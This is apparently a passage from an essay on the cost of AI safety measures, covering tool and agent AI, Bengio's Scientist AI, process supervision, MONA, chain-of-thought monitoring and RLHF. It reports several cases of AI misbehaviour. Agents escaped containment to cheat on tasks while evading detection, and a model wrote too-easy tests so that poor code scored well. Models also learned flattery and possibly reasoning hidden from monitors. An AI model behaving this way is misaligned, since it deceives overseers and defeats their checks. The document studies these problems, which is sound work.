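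Karnofsky distinguished tools from the oracles that MIRI's researchers had discussed, which he understood mainly as agents trapped in a box. A tool would have no wishes that confinement could frustrate. He thought general AI could probably be built as a tool because nearly all existing software worked that way, though he was not highly confident.

Karnofsky also anticipated some objections. If a tool needed more data, it could report this and leave people to collect it. Some developers might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought anyone that reckless would ignore MIRI's safety theories too, so security measures would be needed to stop them. That answer has held up poorly, because the companies selling agents in 2026 are racing one another, as he imagined, but they also employ safety researchers and use much of their work.

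### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year that most of the difficulty lay in the calculation. Google Maps can search a road network with standard methods, but a general problem has far too many possible solutions for a program to score them all. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 30 years, new mathematics and a cluster of computers to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. A tool that found answers of that quality to new problems would have to do original research and write its own programs before a person could choose among its answers.

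Describing the result is also hard. Deep Blue could justify a chess move only with a tree of billions of positions. If a tool reported that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, biologists could not confirm this by reading an explanation, and medicine has no equivalent of the proof checkers that mathematicians use. Programmers might therefore reward the tool for reports that have the right effect on people, which turns the report into a kind of action. In an example that Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

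In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) suggested avoiding this problem by scoring advice on what happens if the client follows it. Suppose an operation adds six years to a patient's life on average, but half of the patients who hear about its risks refuse it. If developers score a program by the average years added across all patients, it scores three for describing the risks and six for hiding them. If they score it by the average years added when a patient has the operation, it scores six either way and gains nothing by hiding the risks.

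This seems right in principle, but developers have trained chatbots on whether people approve of their answers, which rewards flattery. Drexler himself warned that competition might favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without waiting for a person's approval. Programmers tend to involve people only where their judgment helps enough to justify involving them.

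### Branwen's two arguments for agents

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen turned that last point into a forecast. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and worth more to their users.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, and the computer's share falls to nothing, then

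maximum speed-up = 1/h

If a human supervisor causes half of a trading program's delay, improving the program can at most double its speed. As the AI improves, the person causes a growing share of the remaining delay and may eventually add nothing useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

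Chess suits the argument because programs play far better than people and a lost game does little harm. A hospital, by contrast, may be willing to wait for a doctor's approval. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to continue.

The other argument is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a plastic melts. If it picks the temperature for each test, it can halve the range every time, and ten tests will narrow the answer to a tenth of a degree. With tests at random temperatures, it would need more than a thousand. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional strength at the board game Go by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

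Branwen added a short proof that an agent with enough data should do at least as well as any tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it works as a tool, and with enough data it can learn when to do so. The proof is reasonable but establishes little, because it compares only performance and leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes might cause.

Many of Branwen's examples also concern choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine more closely, and a tool can make those too. Even AlphaGo acted only in simulated games, and its developers could have sold a version that merely recommends moves. So even if the most capable systems need trial and error during training, the finished systems may not have to act. But training a network to achieve goals may leave it pursuing goals of its own, and a developer who then confines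 it to answering questions has built the agent in a box that Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

Branwen also doubted that Google Maps is as passive as it looks. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom had raised the more sinister possibility that an oracle could make its questions easier to answer by getting people to simplify the world.

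### Drexler's many services

Drexler thought this debate paid too much attention to single, all-purpose systems. He expected companies to offer a growing range of AI services, each with a limited job, including services for developing new ones. Together, these services could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could. Agents would exist, but as products for particular tasks.

Drexler's main example was translation. A translation service might benefit from knowing more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, but each job ends when the text is finished. Acquiring money or resisting shutdown would only waste effort. He applied the same reasoning to AI research. Designing chips, writing tests and searching for better training methods are separate tasks, so AI could speed up its own development without any system that rewrites itself.

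Drexler also expected people to keep the most important decisions. In markets and on battlefields, the need for speed would push them to hand over tactical control. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and people can evaluate advice about them. Amdahl's law matters much less to a government that takes a month to decide than to a trader who has a few microseconds.

### From chatbots to agents

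ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was close to an oracle. It answered in a text box, and a person had to run any code or send any email it wrote. It lacked the transparency that Karnofsky expected of a tool, because it usually gave one fluent answer instead of a list of scored options, and nobody could inspect the calculation behind it. But it had learned most of what it knew by predicting text, without needing to act. At that point, Karnofsky's picture of AI looked more accurate than Branwen's.

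This changed quickly, partly because turning an answering system into an agent takes little work. A short program gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. Voyager, the Minecraft player that inspired Conjecture, was GPT-4 in a loop like this. Years earlier, one reader of Karnofsky's critique had pointed out that people could use tools to build agents. Branwen later added that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, was already good at imitating agents.

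Developers then began training models to work in such loops, and by 2026 the leading products were agents. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents' economic value by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its November 2026 report put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for the newest public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

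A system that cannot act would score zero on the Remote Labor Index because it would deliver nothing. That score overstates the loss, since a freelancer with a chatbot can still finish every project. The buyer loses the labour an agent would have saved, and the amount depends on the length of the task.

Suppose a person using a tool still has to do a fifth of the work, while an agent takes half an hour to instruct and check. On a one-hour task, the tool takes 12 minutes of the person's time, which is less than the agent takes. On a 27-hour task, the tool takes 5.4 hours. If the agent fails half the time and the person then falls back on the tool, the average is 3.2 hours, including the time spent instructing and checking the agent. With these invented figures, a person who refused to use agents would have lost no time in early 2025 but over two hours per task by late 2026, because agents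 had improved.

Drexler reviewed his predictions in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. Developers still adapted such models for particular jobs, however. He conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that someone would probably build them. Much of the rest of what he predicted has happened. Companies sell AI as a service, AI does a growing share of AI research, and people mostly give agents limited tasks and keep the larger decisions for themselves.

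However, limited tasks have not reliably produced limited behaviour. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. Drexler's argument assumed that developers would penalise side effects and resource use. If training rewards only finishing the task, breaking out of a sandbox can be an efficient way to finish it.

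### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed the most developed recent version of a system that knows a great deal but does not act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called it Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain the available data. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that the data support:

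P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an agent proposes to delete some files, which could cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a probability of 80%, the files are temporary copies and the risk is 0.1%. Under another, which has a probability of 20%, a hospital may still be using them and the risk is 30%. A system that relied on the more likely theory would report 0.1%. Scientist AI would weight each risk by the theory's probability, giving 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 6.1%. If the operator's limit is 1%, it would block the deletion.

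Besides using Scientist AI as a guardrail, Bengio and his co-authors proposed using it to help scientists make discoveries and to help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. They also claimed that it would become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it. If they are right, its alignment tax would shrink with scale, but nobody has yet trained a large enough version to find out.

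The design has several defences against hidden goals. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system can learn to explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training also never rewards an answer for what happens after people hear it, a property called consequence invariance. This addresses Bostrom's worry that a predictor might manipulate the world to make its forecasts come true, because training would not reward it for doing so.

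As a further precaution, users can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. An election forecast then can't become more accurate by swaying voters. But a forecast like this may be wrong about the real world once people hear it. If Scientist AI gave a bank a 5% chance of collapse in a world without the forecast, publishing that number might frighten depositors and raise the actual risk.

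Bengio's team published a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), in mid-2026. His nonprofit, LawZero, summarises the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The system could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training does not encourage this and penalises the inaccuracy it would require, so the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under the stated conditions.

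LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if correct, this conclusion applies only to the quality of predictions. A perfectly honest forecaster would still score zero on the Remote Labor Index. LawZero also acknowledges that its argument rests on assumptions it has not yet tested and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

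### LawZero's funding and results

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the funding as $40 million, probably in Canadian dollars. LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August (LawZero, 2025), and the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

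In September 2026, a few months before its original budget was due to run out, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, more than seven times its starting budget. Few safety-by-design projects have had nearly this much support. If LawZero fails, lack of money will be a less convincing explanation than it was for Conjecture.

LawZero has so far published more arguments than experimental results. One experiment on its research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers sometimes blank out activity during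 training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is in training. But the result is little evidence of whether Scientist AI will work. The page lists no test of a trained Scientist AI against a leading model, so outsiders cannot yet estimate how much accuracy the design would lose or how much extra computation it would need.

### A guard for other systems

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 and had not settled on a product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could attach to existing models. This makes the commercial problem much easier, because Scientist AI would only have to make agents safer at a price their owners would accept, rather than replace them. Arriving late would also matter less than it did for ARIA's gatekeeper, because LawZero hopes to add its guardrail to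 systems already on the market.

A guardrail still makes an agent less useful, because it sometimes blocks harmless actions. If it wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, about 63% of tasks that take 1,000 actions would have at least one needless interruption. Raising the threshold for blocking would reduce these false alarms but let more harmful actions through. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. LawZero intends to examine an agent's history as well as its latest action, which should help, but the guardrail would still need to predict where the steps lead. Its predictions will have to improve as agents take on longer and more specialised tasks.

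Scientist AI is also open to the objection that readers raised against Karnofsky's tools. Anyone with access to an accurate predictor could ask how likely each of 1,000 plans is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. The predictor would have no goals of its own, but together with the user it would form an agent that pursues the user's goal. The better the predictor predicted the consequences of actions, the more capable that agent would be.

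LawZero's planned defence is separate, auditable code that withholds any answer it classifies as too risky. This may stop someone who openly asks how to attack a power station, but it is less likely to stop someone who asks many ordinary questions about electrical equipment and combines the answers elsewhere. Strict limits would also make Scientist AI less useful to the researchers it is meant to help. LawZero is also drawn towards building systems that act, since it describes agentic extensions of Scientist AI as "precisely the directions" of its current research.

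## Rewarding the reasoning steps instead of the result

LawZero wants to train Scientist AI without ever rewarding an answer for its effects on the world. Other researchers have tried a milder version on systems that work through problems in steps, rewarding each step for being sound, whether or not the final result turns out well.

### A right answer from a wrong method

Suppose a language model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, leaving 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid. On 12/24, crossing out the 2s would give 1/4 instead of 1/2.

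Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s. Under outcome supervision, a program compares the final answer with the answer key and rewards the model because 1/4 is correct. Training then makes the model more likely to cross out digits. Under process supervision, a person or a second model checks each step and marks the crossing-out as wrong. A model that divided both numbers by 16 would get full credit under either kind of supervision.

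Outcome supervision would correct this mistake if the model trained on enough fractions, because crossing out digits usually gives wrong answers. It can't correct a bad method that keeps scoring well, such as flattering users to raise their satisfaction ratings.

### Ought's safety argument

Ought, a research group that wanted AI to help with tasks such as reviewing scientific papers, argued for supervising the process. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers could not launch a hundred of these telescopes and keep the design that worked best. They expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan.

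Ought applied the same reasoning to a program that advises a business. If developers reward it for decisions that turn out to be profitable, a capable enough program might find that the easiest way to raise its score is to corrupt the measurements. If they instead reward it for decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves in advance, it gains nothing from a plan whose merits it can't explain. Process supervision would also work for questions whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over several decades.

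This approach depends on breaking a long task into steps that people can judge, and Ought expected strong pressure to abandon it. Engineers can almost always raise the score of a system made of understandable parts by adjusting all the parts together to improve the final result. The parts then no longer do what their labels describe. Ought described the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", echoing Richard Sutton.

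### The first comparison, on school mathematics

Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision. It used a model with 70 billion parameters and school word problems, 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

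For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on human judgments of 9,856 steps. People then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each of the main versions.

| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
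|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of right answers, and outcome supervision needed far less human writing. But with outcome supervision, more of the right answers came with bad reasoning. In one solution, the model correctly worked out how many face masks a man uses in two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

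The figures for wrong steps are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if it counted only errors that both checkers found, and 31.7% if it counted every error that either found.

The reward model trained only on final answers also judged steps fairly well. Its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Spotting a bad step was probably easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not happen outside mathematics, because bad steps in other fields more often lead to results that people rate highly.

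### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

OpenAI tried process supervision on a much larger scale. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a much harder collection. They used the labels to train a version of GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities:

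score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps scored at 0.98 each gets an overall score of 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.3, the overall score falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained model picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. The researchers also tested the same methods on 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each. The step-trained model chose a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority vote.

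These comparisons were not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different data. The answer-trained model's training set was about ten times larger, while the people labelling steps had concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Process supervision produced better results at every amount of data tested.

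Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics. In the terms used by Jan Leike, a co-author, the performance tax was negative, but there was still a development tax because people had to label the steps. The tests scored only final answers, so they showed that the method thought to be safer was more capable, but the evidence that it improved the reasoning came mainly from DeepMind's smaller study.

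OpenAI's team used the reward model's scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which write out long workings before they answer. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open about its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

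DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. A program rewarded correct final answers and the use of a set format, and ignored the content of the reasoning. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the program compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts get the right answer and all 16 use the right format, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any bad steps. An attempt that reached 1/4 by crossing out the 6s would get the same +1.7 as one that divided properly.

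DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold a model back. During training, its R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches without anyone showing it how.

DeepSeek had also tried step rewards and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is hard to scale. Third, a model trained against a learned judge eventually finds ways to score well without reasoning well, so developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek agreed that step-trained reward models were good at choosing among finished answers, the use OpenAI had tested, but found their benefit during large-scale training too small to justify the extra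 computation. It gave no scores for the attempt and said that its failure did not prove the approach couldn't work.

The third reason applies equally to a learned judge of final answers, and DeepSeek avoided those for reasoning tasks too. It preferred rewards that a simple program could check, and proof checkers are useful in training because they provide such rewards. Many problems in mathematics and programming have checkable answers, so the alternative to step rewards there was a signal that was exact, easy to compute and hard to game. DeepSeek's experience is therefore weaker evidence against step rewards in law or medicine, where such a signal rarely exists.

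### Labelling steps by machine

Researchers kept working on ways to label steps without human labelers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common one, in which a model finishes the problem many times from a given step and a program counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If most do, the step gets a high score.

This removes most of the labour, but also much of the safety argument, because the step labels still measure outcomes. Once the model has crossed out the 6s in 16/64, nearly every continuation will end in 1/4, which is correct, so the worst step in the solution gets an excellent score.

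### MONA and the price of foresight

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a stricter form of process supervision for agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what it makes possible later. An agent can therefore learn a plan whose early steps look harmless but set up a high score that it doesn't deserve. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what the agent maximises at each step:

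- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made before anyone sees the results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which the researchers scored on the model's own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, so its poor code received high scores. With MONA, its training scores were lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. A developer who looked only at the training scores would have wrongly concluded that MONA made the model worse at programming.

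In another experiment, on loan applications, the researchers rigged the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They penalised the model for mentioning nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that used nationality anyway. The MONA model did not, and scored about as well as possible without it. It scored up to 30 percentage points lower as a result, but a real lender would willingly give up accuracy that depended on nationality.

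Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on simulated results instead of judgment, and the model went back to using nationality. This is direct evidence that automatic step labels like those just described would undo MONA's protection.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. With MONA, it would probably never have learned that move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for AI systems at the time, because they considered the dangers still limited and thought developers should try better monitoring first. They wrote this in January 2025, before the incidents of 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks.

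MONA is difficult to adopt because developers would need it most when it would sacrifice the most performance. The more an AI system's abilities exceed its overseer's, the more it could gain from strategies the overseer doesn't understand, and the more dangerous those strategies could be.

### Reasoning that people can read

Outcome training had an unexpected benefit for safety because it led the leading models to write down much of their reasoning in ordinary language. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why this text, called a chain of thought, makes them more capable. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word, but it can carry the calculation further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back.

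Developers can read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour with almost no loss of capability, since the model would write it anyway. OpenAI said in 2025 that doing so had helped it catch a model misbehaving during training. MYCIN's explanations were also a by-product, in that case of a debugging tool. But they showed the actual rules behind MYCIN's advice, whereas a chain of thought is an incomplete record. Uesato and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that most of the reasoning might happen inside the network.

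In July 2025, 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity and recommended that developers of leading models consider how their decisions affect it.

There were two main reasons to expect models' written reasoning to stay readable. First, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard enough tasks. Second, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on request.

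Keeping the text readable can still take effort. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, so for the final R1 model DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

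Rewarding the content of the reasoning is riskier. If developers penalise a model whenever its chain of thought looks suspicious, its reasoning may look better without its behaviour improving. Process supervision conflicts with monitoring here because it trains the reasoning to meet people's standards, while monitoring works best when the model has no reason to make its reasoning look good.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

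When a model reasons in writing, each word it chooses from a list of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state behind that choice is a vector of thousands of numbers. A model that passed the vector directly to its next step could keep far more of what it had worked out, but people would have no written reasoning to read. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

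In September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had taken a small step in this direction with its new model, Astra. According to an unnamed source, Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it runs its calculation through the same layers several times before writing each word. Hashim explains that this gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, but also lets the model compute more before writing anything down.

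OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report. He replied that the company cares deeply about readable reasoning and that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so if he is right, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Both men had signed the 2025 position paper. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also warned against a race into unmonitorability. The article also notes that under the EU's code of practice, the reports on monitorability that the position paper requested are to be filed with the EU's AI Office.

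Pachocki's figure is somewhat reassuring, but depth is only one factor in how much a model can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that models also reason better without text when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its chain of thought, which weakens the reassurance from March. The measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

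The finding about perplexity is more worrying than the report about Astra. A company can avoid recurrent depth by accepting a somewhat more expensive model, but forgoing improvements to its base models would mean giving up one of the main sources of progress. In 2025, developers gave up almost nothing to keep reasoning readable, but preserving it may soon require them to sacrifice capability.

Training might preserve some monitorability with less work. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that helps an observer predict what it will do. Suppose an observer who sees only the request thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent will delete a file. If reading the reasoning justifiably raises that to 95%, it has removed about 0.7 of the original one bit of uncertainty. The method gives a larger reward for reasoning that removes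 more uncertainty. It doesn't require anyone to label steps, and it doesn't penalise the model when its reasoning reveals something bad.

The researchers tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one because it had been trained against a monitor, and the reward helped in every case. In a sense this brings back rewards for reasoning steps, but for how much they reveal rather than whether they are correct. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training, particularly as models get better at reasoning without text.

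According to draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing how to move beyond reading chains of thought by December 2026. Draganover asks every leading developer to publish how the time horizons of its models without written reasoning change as the base models improve. OpenAI has already done so.

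## Safety training added to the leading models

Most developers who want a safer model use the same architecture as the leading models and add further training, so the safer version benefits from progress in the dominant approach. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgments of a model's answers into a reward for training.

### How preferences become a reward

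Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, not to do what users ask. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

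About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs in which one answer beats another.

Third, the team used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

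P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

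reward = r − β ln(P_new / P_start)

P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to the answer. The team set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.14 points. With β at 0 or at 2, people rated the results poorly.

### What InstructGPT lost and got back

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to behave. Contractors who had not helped train the model had similar preferences.

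On standard tests, though, human feedback made the largest model worse. The team reduced the damage by mixing in ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, so that the model kept practising what it had already learned. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Feedback training alone | With original training data mixed in |
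|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2.

Mixing roughly doubled the time that this stage of training took, but the final run for the largest InstructGPT still used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF was a low-tax technique.

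That conclusion needs a qualification, because the contractors' instructions for the training data put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways. For example, it made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising (21% of the time instead of 41%). But it was also more likely to follow harmful instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps their models' greatest limitation. When the prompt asked for biased text, InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The low alignment tax they reported is therefore mostly the tax on making a model follow instructions. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, noted that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which might add a tax of their own.

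### Whether larger models pay less

Anthropic measured the alignment tax in models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, starting with a very mild intervention. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before every request. On two programming tests, this prompt made small models much worse, apparently by confusing them, but made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters somewhat better. It slightly worsened the performance of models of every size on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing anything, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

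In 2022 Anthropic tried a stronger method of safety training. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons between model answers. In one, people asked for help and chose the better answer. In the other, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and marked the worse answer.

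Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, presumably because the more helpful answer to a harmful request is the one that assists with it. Larger reward models were better at learning both. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

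RLHF on both datasets severely lowered the test scores of small language models. The two largest models scored higher on questions without worked examples and about the same on questions with them. Bai and colleagues answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capabilities with "an almost-categorical no".

They acknowledged that the gains were modest and that a well-chosen prompt did slightly better than RLHF on programming problems. They also noted that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have been better suited to large models.

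OpenAI's results do not fit the idea that the loss of capability from safety training disappears in larger models. Before the team mixed in the original training data, feedback training lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's SQuADv2 score by 10.8 points and the 175-billion-parameter model's by 17.8. The difference between OpenAI's results and Anthropic's may come from their choice of tests or the details of training. Larger models did lose less capability among those Anthropic trained in 2021 and 2022, but it would be risky to assume that this holds for all models.

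### The safety tax on reasoning models

Safety training again reduced capability in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an open 32-billion-parameter model that others had already trained to reason at length, and trained it for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning about harmful questions.

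| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
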